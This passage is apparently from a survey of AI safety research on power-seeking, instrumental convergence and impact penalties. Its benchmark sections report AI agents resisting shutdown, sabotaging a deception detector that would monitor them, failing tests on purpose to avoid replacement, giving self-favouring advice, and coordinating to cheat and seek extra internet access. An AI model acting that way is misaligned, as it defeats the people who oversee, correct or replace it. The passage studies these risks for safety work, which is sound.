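The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a real chance at near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would prefer such power to almost anything else. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict behaviour best for agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining such power, unless their other prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require them to sacrifice too much. It would predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful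 people have no hope of near-absolute power. This makes the thesis hard to test, because it predicts least about the agents available for testing.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Alexander Turner, who led the 2021 paper on the power theorem, later criticised it for treating reward as the thing a trained agent pursues. Training uses reward to adjust a network, and the adjustments may leave the network with tendencies other than maximising reward. Proofs about optimal policies are therefore weak evidence about the policies that training produces. Turner still considered the results informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that choose according to outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

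One reply is to drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves similar tendencies for any retargetable decision-maker, which roughly means one whose choices can be redirected from one set of options to another by rearranging which outcomes its goal favours. Many decision procedures have this property, including some that learn from experience and are far from optimal. The more outcomes an action leaves open, the more ways there are to redirect the agent towards it.

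*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) then considers which goals training can and can't rule out. It assumes that the agent learns some goal, not necessarily the training reward, and looks at all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

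Suppose the agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training has not constrained the rewards of these new states, so rearranging them gives another goal that fits the training just as well. In this model the agent visits the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, staying in one state from the next step onwards gives the agent ten times that state's reward (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on).

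A goal that makes shutdown the best choice must therefore assign it a higher reward than any state the agent can revisit. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of these states gives a goal for which carrying on is better. With n such states there are n different swaps, so for every goal that makes shutdown the best choice, there are at least n that lead the agent to avoid it. At least n/(n+1) of the goals compatible with training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, the same fraction as in the case of the two doors.

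Krakovna and Kramar also state that they assume a finite environment, a high discount factor, no negative rewards, and a training process that picks at random from the compatible goals. The assumption about negative rewards matters because, without it, an agent that kept running could receive the same negative rewards repeatedly, and the growing loss would give it a reason to shut down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent's goal is picked at random from its possible rearrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but nothing in his upbringing made the swapped values likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do would increase the number of wicked rearrangements without making him any more likely to be wicked. Likewise, most rearrangements of an agent's goal may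 lead it to avoid shutdown even though training had almost no chance of producing them.

Thorstad is right that a count of possible goals isn't a probability. But training gave the CoinRun agent the wrong one of two goals compatible with its training, so developers can't assume that training will produce the right one. Krakovna and Kramar establish that good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out resistance to shutdown in a new situation. How often resistance occurs depends on which goals training tends to produce, and finding that out takes experiments.

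### Measuring self-preservation

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself. The agent might have to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. In one scenario, a research assistant finds out that stopping for a security update means permanent deletion, and that nobody would be likely to notice if it carried on. The paper defines self-preservation as acting to stop, delay or undo a decision to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain the agent, whatever the agent's reason. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and fixed rules were used to check the record of tool use for whether the person got the outcome they needed.

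Agents running on 15 models from six developers showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the person needed never happened. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from the same developer. Agents resisted most often when the decision was to give up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes. Decisions to accept shutdown ranked near the middle for resistance.

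These rates don't estimate how often agents resist in ordinary use. In the basic scenarios, Zhang and colleagues made every pressure they could think of favour self-preservation. When they replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Some of the behaviour they count is also mild. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which a cautious employer might prefer.

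The thesis predicts more than resistance. It predicts resistance as a means to something else. Zhang and colleagues tested whom the behaviour protects with matched pairs of scenarios, which kept the decision the same but changed who bore the cost:

| Decision | Cost falls on the agent | Matched version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | 21% mislabelled deceptive ones when the detector would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee |
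| Take a short knowledge test | 24% failed on purpose when a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% resisted | 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes |
| Make a cost cut | 51% resisted when it removed the agent | 64% when it removed an ordinary tool |

The result for the clinic's notes fits the thesis well, because the agents gave themselves up fairly readily until their survival served a further purpose. The result for the ordinary tool fits less well, because an agent that defends a tool just as often as itself may be reluctant to remove useful things. The knowledge test result suggests something else, since the agents had no obvious further goal that replacement would have frustrated. When agents showed self-preservation, they cited the consequences for themselves 37%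 of the time, for the task 30% of the time and for other people 19% of the time. These stated reasons are weak evidence, because what the agents said matched what they did in only 43% of these episodes.

An agent can also favour itself without taking any action, by giving biased advice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, April 2026) tests for this bias with 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its AI system with one that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model assesses the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If it advises against switching for a two-point gain in one role, it should do the same in the other. The benchmark measures how often a model advises keeping the old system when it is the old system and switching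 when it is the new one.

The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Models in the old system's role often invented costs of switching that they dismissed in the other role. Letting a model reason at length usually lowered the rate. One Qwen3 model had a rate of 76.6%, compared with 33.2% for its reasoning counterpart.

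The design doesn't depend on asking a model whether it wants to survive, since developers can easily train it to answer that question well. But a model that simply argues for whichever side it has been assigned would also score high, even if it had no interest in survival. Migliarini and colleagues therefore had the same models judge the same pairs as outsiders. When the replacement was only slightly better, the models often kept the old system even as outsiders, so some of the reluctance was ordinary caution. When the gain was larger, they chose the replacement as outsiders, but the strongly biased models still argued for keeping themselves when they were the ones being replaced.

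A low score is also ambiguous. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with worse reported scores. It may have been deferring to the challenger instead of weighing the evidence.

Both benchmarks show that some current models act or advise in favour of their own continuation, and that models differ greatly. Neither tests convergence directly, because the thesis concerns agents with very different final goals, whereas these models learned from similar text and had similar training. If they behave alike, they may have learned the same habits from human writing about self-preservation. A better test would give otherwise identical agents a wide range of goals and see whether they still sought the same means. The low rates don't refute the thesis either, since Omohundro's drives are tendencies that designers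 can counteract. But they do show that a capable agent need not display the tendency in every test that gives it the chance, which lends some support to Thorstad's position.

There is less evidence about gaining resources. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined an incident during OpenAI's testing. More than 1,200 agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately, and they set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was struck that the agents also worked hard to get better internet access. They had no specific plan for it, and in their written reasoning they described it as a general capability that might help the group. This is very close to what Omohundro predicted, but the agents all had the same kind of task, so the incident can't show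 that different goals lead to the same means.

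## Why a general penalty was proposed, and what each worry asks of it

A designer could respond to both worries by writing more rules. The box-carrying robot would lose reward for breaking a vase, scraping a wall or shorting out a socket, and for disabling its off switch or copying itself to another computer. Amodei and colleagues considered having each task's designer handle side effects this way, but thought a general method was worth looking for.

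### One penalty instead of many prohibitions

A general penalty was proposed mainly because the task is usually the easy part of the reward to write. Turner et al., in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, note that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, while penalising all its possible side effects is hard. Lindner and colleagues say that in practice a designer writes a reward, sees what the agent does, corrects the reward and tries again. Even after many rounds, the agent may do something harmful in a situation it hasn't met before. Each round adds a rule only against damage that somebody has already noticed or thought of, whereas a penalty on disruption in general would also apply to damage nobody had foreseen.

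A general penalty might also carry over from one task to another. A company with painting, cleaning and delivery robots in one office could write three task rewards and a single penalty. Amodei and colleagues suggest training the task and the penalty with separate parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so that engineers can keep the penalty when they replace the task. Showing that a penalty is safe on one task might then make it easier to show the same on the next. They proposed this without experimental results, and it has limits, since a penalty that suits painting and cleaning robots would be little use to a demolition robot, which has to knock down walls.

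Lists work even less well against power-seeking. A vase that the designer forgot to list is safe unless it is in the robot's way. But if the robot has a reason to stay switched on and the designer prohibits only disabling the switch, the robot has a reason to look for another way to stay on, such as locking the door to the room with the switch. A better planner will find more of these ways. A penalty on gaining power by any means would remove the reason to look, as long as the formula counts every way of gaining power.

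Alexander Turner also wanted a safeguard that would work if other attempts at alignment failed. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner starts from the premise that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and investigates whether we can still build smart agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own. A safeguard that depended on the agent having learned what people value would fail exactly when the agent had learned the wrong values. Ideally, a designer could write an impact measure without knowing much about human values.

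### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner had a reason to think such a safeguard was possible. Around 2020, Turner proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that goals conflicting with what people want tend to have catastrophic optimal policies, because those goals give an agent reasons to seek power. Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys somebody's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for almost everyone, whatever they want.

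The argument for using the conjecture in a safeguard has six steps:

1. People can recover from most losses as long as they keep control over the future, so a catastrophe for humanity normally involves losing that control.
2. An agent has a reason to take control from people only if this helps it achieve its own goal.
3. Gaining control would help with most goals.
4. Agents with different goals compete for control, so one agent's gain eventually becomes a loss for others.
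5. So when a badly chosen goal has a catastrophic best policy, the reason is usually that the policy gains power.
6. So an agent with no reason to gain power has no catastrophic best policy.

Only step 3 is supported by a theorem, the result about optimal policies and power, and even that step is disputed. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow found that random desires produce no bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or gaining resources.

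Turner argues for steps 1 and 4 informally. Much of what people value adds up over different places and times, so a loss in one place doesn't spoil everything else, and people who still have energy, resources and time can build something good again. To explain the competition in step 4, Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, with identical reward functions that reward each agent for its own power. They still come into conflict because each could do more with the resources the other holds.

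Step 2 is mostly an assumption, though Turner is fairly sure of it except for "evil" goals that value harm for its own sake. It also leaves out accidents. Turner accepts as an exception that an AI could trigger a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, without gaining anything. The conjecture also covers only a single capable AI, not the combined effects of many people deploying such systems.

Step 6 doesn't follow from the conjecture as Turner worded it. One reader compared the conjecture to the claim that people teleported to the Moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that they would survive if they had oxygen. The reader thought Turner meant the stronger claim that whenever an ordinary goal has a catastrophic best policy, seeking power is the reason. Step 6 does follow from the stronger claim, but that claim covers only agents that would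 need more power to cause a catastrophe. An agent that already runs the power grid may have enough.

The conjecture also claims that badly chosen goals usually have catastrophic best policies, but step 6 doesn't need this claim. Thorstad would reject it and point to the agent that slightly overvalues green tea. A designer can agree with Thorstad and still want the safeguard. If the few bad goals that lead to catastrophe all do so because the agent gains power, removing its reason to gain power still removes the danger.

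In 2020, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it was true, Turner saw an 85% chance that a penalty on power, in the intuitive sense, would prevent catastrophe. This implies a chance of about 60% that both hold. Turner gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Turner has since warned that the conjecture, like the work on the power theorem, wrongly treats a reward function as the agent's goal.

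### Penalising losses and penalising gains

To avoid side effects, a designer needs a penalty on the options that an agent destroys. To curb power-seeking, a designer needs a penalty on the abilities that it gains. Let Δ be the change in the agent's attainable utility for some auxiliary reward, compared with the baseline:

Δ = V(actual state) − V(baseline)

A penalty on losses is max(−Δ, 0), which is zero unless the ability has fallen. A penalty on gains is max(Δ, 0). The absolute value |Δ| penalises changes in either direction.

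Suppose the auxiliary reward for putting a flower in the vase is worth 0.73 to the robot as long as the vase is whole and the robot is running, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

| What the robot does | Δ | Penalty on losses | Penalty on gains | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashes the vase | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Disables its off switch just before somebody uses it | +0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
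| Catches the vase after somebody drops it | +0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Experiments show the same difference. In a gridworld called Survival, an off switch ends the run before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. In DeepMind's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. An agent that disables the switch can pass a test for side effects, because it hasn't destroyed any of the options that the penalty counts, but it fails a test for power-seeking. The choice of penalty had almost no effect in the gridworlds for testing side effects, so those tests alone would not have exposed the problem.

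Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot kept its bucket of water away from delicate electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water near them. One way to discourage the robot from bringing the water close is to penalise empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the state that follows. If the robot can choose between two actions that each lead with certainty to a different state, its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With eight such actions, it is 3 bits.

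A robot that is penalized for having power may smash a vase now to reduce its penalty later. Once the vase is in pieces, the robot can no longer choose whether to break it, so it has less influence over the room. But it has also caused the side effect that the designer wanted to avoid.

Empowerment is also a poor measure of power in the everyday sense. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses adds at most one bit to the agent's empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is at the maximum, though the agent may have very little impact.

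Penalising both losses and gains addresses both worries, but it also penalises good behaviour. In the table, the robot gets the same penalty for catching the vase as for smashing it, and with only the flower reward, catching the vase is penalised as much as disabling the off switch. Adding auxiliary rewards would help separate those last two actions. Suppose there are a hundred possible jobs, each worth 0.73 to a running robot, and only one of them needs the vase. Disabling the switch still changes the average by 0.73, while catching the vase changes it by only 0.0073. But smashing the vase also changes it by only 0.0073. A broad average works well for measuring power, but a penalty for side effects needs to give more weight to the particular things people care about.

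A penalty on gains can also hinder changes that people want. Krakovna has pointed out that the off switch in Survival could represent a supervisor's decision, which the agent should respect, or an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove. The penalty is the same in both cases.

### Four uses for an impact measure

Researchers have proposed four uses for an impact measure, and a penalty that is good enough for one may be inadequate for another.

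Some researchers would use an impact penalty as a regulariser on a goal that is roughly right. In machine learning, a regulariser discourages a model from fitting limited data too closely. An impact penalty could similarly discourage an agent from making large changes based on limited evidence about what people want. The agent might begin by doing the laundry and the dishes. Its designers would lower the penalty as the evidence grew, and the agent might eventually run a company.

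An impact measure could also limit the damage a network does while its designers test whether it has learned a goal that nobody intended. They could remove the penalty before deployment. But a penalty in the training reward doesn't guarantee that the network's own goal includes it, so this use would require designers to understand and constrain what the network has learned.

The third use is to limit an AI that has a narrow job, such as answering questions or carrying out one task. We want a question-answering system to find the correct answer without changing the world to make its answer correct. The penalty applies for as long as the system runs, so it must remain effective against any plan the system finds.

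Finally, research on impact measures might help people think more clearly about AI, even if nobody ever uses one. This use interested Turner most. Trying to penalise power led Turner to define it, and then to prove when optimal policies seek it. People can use these definitions and theorems without accepting the penalty. However, one could defend almost any research by saying that it clarifies things, so this doesn't show that impact deserves priority over other confusing concepts.

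### The case for pessimism

Turner was not very optimistic about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's work, wrote that research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner responded by starting an online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, and opened it with a list of reasons for such pessimism.

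A penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and training takes longer if designers start with a heavy penalty and lower it slowly until the agent becomes useful. Companies racing each other will want to skip these steps. If people can build powerful AI but can't align it, every developer has to keep its penalty in place, because any developer that removes it or lowers it too far could cause the catastrophe the others were trying to avoid.

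One reply is to make the penalty easier to compute. Turner et al. report only modest overhead in their larger environments, and Turner later proposed a version that requires little more than predicting how well the agent could do at its main goal. But this doesn't help a company whose agent avoids gaining resources while a competitor's agent takes them.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks an impact measure can't easily be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful at once. A penalty so heavy that the agent never acts might be objective and safe, but the agent would be useless. Krakovna responds by giving up some objectivity. She thinks an impact measure can depend on human values as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them.

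Another participant objected that adding a penalty to a task reward works only if both are correct. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each paperclip and a penalty of 1,000 for taking over a factory. It will take over the factory if it expects this to produce more than 1,000 extra paperclips, even if the penalty measures the impact perfectly. Armstrong and Levinstein's ceiling on the reward for success would prevent this if the penalty for the takeover is larger than the ceiling.

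The objection that avoiding harm isn't enough to reach a good future is harder to answer. A penalty on power restricts agents with good goals as much as agents with bad ones. Turner accepts that an agent under such a penalty probably couldn't secure a good future by itself, for example by stopping other people's dangerous AI. But it could still do useful work, because even an imperfect task reward contains some information about what we want. And since the agent wouldn't have gained power over us, we could switch it off if we disliked the results.

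Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that people will need this kind of help. Christiano expects AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people have to rely on it to get anything done and can no longer choose where they are going. This could happen without any agent having more impact than its designers intended. Low impact would matter most if everyone had decided not to transform the world with AI and was worried about doing so by accident, which Christiano considers possible but unlikely. Turner had no good answer and listed the same concern among the reasons for pessimism.

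These arguments are mainly about AI powerful enough to transform the world, and some are weaker against a penalty for present-day coding agents. A customer whose agent might delete a production database has a reason to pay for a more careful one, so competition could encourage developers to use the penalty. In 2020, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of attainable utility preservation would solve side effects for agents below human level across a very wide range of real-world tasks. Another participant in the discussion suspected that harmful side effects in the real world are too complex for a penalty to capture. The same participant argued that if a penalty prevented only catastrophes, people still couldn't safely give the AI an ordinary job such as inventing a better widget.

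## Penalising change in the world

The crude deviation measure in the vase example counted only broken vases. To cover damage that nobody listed, a designer could instead count every difference between the world with the agent and the world without it, but every action makes an enormous number of differences.

### Why counting every change fails

The reference page *low impact* considers an agent that tries to affect as few variables as possible. Even the electrons moving in the agent's transistors slightly influence everything that a light signal from them could ever reach. So every action affects every variable and gets the same maximum penalty. Subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which option is best, so the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. This failure might not appear until the agent learned more physics, because an agent with a simple model of the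 world would think that its actions left most things untouched.

The designer could instead add up each atom's distance from where it would otherwise have been. Small disturbances then add little to the total at first, but in a chaotic process such as the weather, they soon grow into large ones. A year after the robot crosses the room, air molecules all over the world may be in different places as a result. If the robot also causes a hurricane on purpose, the total hardly rises, because crossing the room would already have displaced those molecules.

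The amount of matter moved is a poor measure of impact even without chaos. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid these problems by counting only effects that the AI can predict. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that this vote decides it. They don't think the breakfast should count as high impact, because any number of minor events could have swung such an election. Before breakfast, the AI couldn't predict which way the apricots would push the voter, so Alice's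 chance of winning was about 50% whatever it served.

Armstrong explained in an early forum post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 towns, and switching on the AI will affect which one, but nobody can tell how. Each town's chance is 1% with the AI and 1% without it. If the AI estimates the two probabilities and then subtracts, the difference is zero for every town. If it instead estimates the difference between the two actual futures, it can be 99% sure the hurricane will hit a different town, so the difference is large.

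A measure that ignores unpredictable effects may permit serious harm. *Low impact* raises the question of whether an agent could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on what is measured. If the poison will kill 100 people out of a million at random, each person's chance of dying rises by only 1 in 10,000, but the expected number of deaths rises by 100. Measuring the death toll would therefore detect harm that a separate check on each person would barely register.

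Predictability also depends on who is predicting. An AI with a good enough model of the voter would know that choosing apricots would get Alice elected, and if Bob would have won without the AI, its choice of breakfast would count as a large impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an agent predicts the detailed results of its actions, the larger this kind of penalty becomes, until doing nothing looks best. In the voter's case the penalty isn't obviously wrong, since an AI that knew this much would be choosing the winner. But it would also foresee distant results of thousands of ordinary acts, such as opening one door rather than another, and would be penalised for all of them.

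Lindner and colleagues think this matters most for typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for almost any task. A heavy penalty on an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, interferes much less with normal work. They also reject making the agent worse at predicting as a remedy, because it needs good predictions to avoid side effects. The problem does have some limit, because chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty, as the research group AI Impacts notes. An agent may therefore be unable to predict next year's hurricanes, though it might still predict what one voter eats for breakfast.

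### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several formulas for the penalty R, each comparing the future with the AI on to the future with it off. They imagine that the signal to start the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X that the gas blocks it. P(A | X) is the probability of A given that the AI is on.

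Comparing complete descriptions of the world doesn't work, since any such description either includes a running AI or doesn't. It therefore has zero probability on one side or the other. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by describing each world with a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values count as the same. If V is one complete list of values, the penalty is

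R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The designer must leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but could include the electricity use of a whole county if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions or billions of varied variables, an AI couldn't gain much power without affecting some of them.

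Under this formula, however, adding variables weakens the penalty. Suppose there are ten independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low without the AI. Each of the 1,024 possible lists then has a probability of 1/1,024. If the AI forces the first variable to be high, half the lists double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so the largest change is 1/1,024. With 20 variables, the same interference changes each list's probability by only about one in a million. Armstrong's earlier post instead added up the differences over all the lists, which gives 1 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of their maximum, and a sum like this would be a better choice.

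A penalty that sums changes in listed variables doesn't stop an AI from taking over while keeping each variable near its expected value, or from tampering with the instruments that measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables as it liked, but they intend the penalty to stop it from gaining that control.

One reader of the earlier post objected that the penalty could drive an AI to seize power, because the AI would need vast technology to cancel the butterfly effects of its own existence. In the reader's example, an AI answers a mathematical question, and the answer makes somebody sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself. Another reader replied that tracing a hurricane back to a sneeze is exponentially hard. If the AI can't do this, its two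 probabilities for the hurricane are equal and it has nothing to cancel. The objection is therefore strongest for effects the AI can foresee, and a more capable AI can foresee more of them.

### How much the switch matters

For an AI that is about to take over the world, whether somebody switches it on is among the most important facts about the future. For a harmless spam filter, it is a minor detail. Armstrong and Levinstein turn this into a penalty by taking a large set of utility functions and asking how much X changes the expected value of each:

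R = max over u and S of |E(u | S, X) − E(u | S, ¬X)|

Here u is one of the utility functions, S is any collection of facts from a large pool, and E is the expected value. They suggest that the AI could choose a class of functions that probably includes whatever people care about, and that designers should add others in case the class has gaps. The positions of atoms then count only if they affect one of these functions.

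The formula needs some repairs before anyone could use it. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 leaves its preferences the same but multiplies its contribution to R by 1,000, so the designer has to put all the functions on a common scale. Taking the maximum over S also penalises the breakfast, even though its effect on the election is unpredictable. Let u be 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Without special knowledge, the expected value of u is 0.5 whether or not the AI is on. But S might include the facts that the vote is tied, that the AI would serve apricots and that apricots would lead the last voter to choose Alice. Given those facts, the expected value is 1 with the AI and 0 without it. Since the formula uses the S with the largest difference, the breakfast gets a very high penalty unless the designer excludes such facts from the pool.

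Choosing the functions is harder. If the set is too narrow, the AI can destroy something that no function in it measures. If the set includes every possible function, some will depend only on the arrangement of air molecules, and the penalty will again count every change.

### Whether anyone could tell

Suppose somebody lived in London in the nineteenth century, and no evidence available today could settle whether they existed. Armstrong and Levinstein take this as a clear case of low impact, and propose that an AI should be equally hard to detect. They imagine an ideal observer with unlimited computing power who examines the world some time later, perhaps after 50 years:

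R = E′ |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|

Here g is what the observer finds, b is background information from before X, and P is the observer's probability. E′ is the AI's own expectation, since the AI has to estimate what the observer would conclude.

An ideal observer who saw all the evidence might always detect the AI, however careful it had been. So they also suggest revealing a random fraction ρ of the evidence and finding the smallest ρ at which the observer can expect odds of more than ten to one for the correct answer. An AI that had transformed the planet would leave traces in almost any sample, whereas the observer might need nearly all the evidence to detect one that had made a few extra paperclips.

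Armstrong and Levinstein set R equal to this smallest ρ, which reverses the intended penalty. The careful AI has the larger ρ, so their utility function, u − μR, penalises it more. A designer could fix this by using 1 − ρ instead.

A more serious problem is that the penalty depends on how detectable a change is, rather than how important it is. If the AI put a small plaque in every town to record its visit, any observer could detect this, though the plaques would be harmless. The AI would receive no penalty for a murder that left no evidence. The penalty also gives an AI a reason to hide its work from the people who asked for it. In an example from *low impact*, people ask an AI to paint all cars pink, and the AI could reduce its effects by obscuring their vision so that they don't notice the new colour.

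### The shape of the future

Armstrong and Levinstein's last suggestion is to compare only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their variances or their number of peaks, without trying to match up worlds. Without a powerful AI, the future could go many ways, so the probability is widely spread. An AI optimising the world for its goal would concentrate the probability on the outcomes it wants.

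The standard way to compare two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = sum over worlds w of P(w) · log[P(w)/Q(w)]

Let P be the distribution with the AI off and Q the distribution with it on. A world in which the gas blocked the signal has positive probability under P and zero probability under Q, so the formula divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. This happens whatever the AI does, so the penalty can't guide a choice between actions.

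Armstrong and Levinstein propose trying a bounded Bregman divergence, from another family of formulas for comparing distributions, but leave open whether it would work. The simplest member of the family, the sum of (P(w) − Q(w))², suggests that it would work only in part. No world has a positive probability under both P and Q, so the formula reduces to the sum of P(w)² plus the sum of Q(w)², which depends only on how concentrated each distribution is. If each distribution is spread evenly over 1,000 worlds, the total is 0.002. If the AI forces one world to occur, the total is 1.001, so the penalty is much larger. But if the AI kills everyone and leaves the other details to chance, so that any of 1,000 dead worlds is equally likely, the total is 0.002 again. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the general weakness that two distributions can look alike even though one of them describes a world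 rebuilt around the AI's goal.

### Letting the useful effects through

Any of these penalties also applies to the good the AI does. If its advice makes its owners rich, they are richer than they would have been without it, and the difference counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to exempt the AI's output. If O is the message that the AI sends, the coarse-grained penalty becomes

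R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

A separate system sends random messages when the AI is off, so that the message O has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty then excludes the message's effects and applies only to others, such as those of an AI that has escaped and is gathering resources. It therefore does not protect against a dangerous message.

A variant instead exempts a result from the penalty. Suppose the AI must recommend one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The owners later announce whether the chosen stock did best. Without the AI, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of announcing success. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's advice succeeded with the world in which a random pick succeeded. The AI can therefore make success much more likely, but the rest of the world should look as it would if the owners had been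 lucky.

### Distance between states

Amodei and colleagues discuss a simpler penalty, the distance d(s, s₀) between the present state and the initial one. They call it very naive, partly because it also penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. This problem comes from using the initial state as the baseline. Even with a better baseline, the designer would still have to choose how to describe a state and how to measure distance, and the penalty may be very sensitive to both choices.

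Their example is a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the state records the angle of its blades, but not if the state records only that the fan is on. If the robot brushes against the fan and sets it back by a quarter turn, the room differs from the baseline by 90 degrees for the rest of the run under the first description, and not at all under the second. Units cause a similar problem. If the state gives positions in millimetres and uses 1 or 0 to record whether the vase is intact, moving the box three metres counts 3,000 times as much as breaking the vase.

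Coarser descriptions help to some extent. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should look at totals instead of modelling every customer. But chaotic effects can show up in coarse features too, as when a small disturbance changes the weather. An advanced agent might also benefit from changing how it represents the world, and its designers would then no longer control how coarse the description is.

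A distance between states can account for randomness if it compares many states at once. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested agents on grids that follow the Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. Some grids contain "spawners" that create new cells at random, so two runs quickly diverge even if the agent does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore recorded 1,000 states after the agent had finished and another 1,000 from a run without the agent, and compared how often each type of cell occupied each square.

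The distance between the two maps is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth. Moving a cell by one square adds 0.20 to the distance, moving it by five squares adds 0.76, and creating or removing a cell adds 1. Two random patches of similar density come out close together, as they should. Even two runs without an agent differed by about 10% of the average number of random cells, though taking four times as many samples would halve this error.

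This is about the easiest case for a designer, because the grid already divides the world into squares and a few types of cell. Wainwright and Eckersley still call their distance somewhat ad hoc. They use it only to score agents after training, since an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the test rather than to avoid side effects in general.

### Empowerment

Penalising empowerment avoids the need for a distance between states, because empowerment measures how much the agent could influence the next state, whatever it actually does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

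Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, or how many bits an observer learns about one from seeing the other. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where H is uncertainty in bits. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent can bring about many different states and each action has a predictable result.

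Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | S′) and can't be more than H(A), the uncertainty about the action. That limits the button that cuts power to a million homes to 1 bit. The homes all go dark together, so an observer who has seen one of them learns nothing more from the other 999,999. The same arithmetic ranks other devices in a strange order:

| What the agent controls | Empowerment |
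|---|---|
| A switch for one lamp | 1 bit |
| A button that cuts power to a million homes | 1 bit |
| The same button, if it works only half the time | 0.32 bits |
| Twenty lamps that it can set separately, all in one step | 20 bits |

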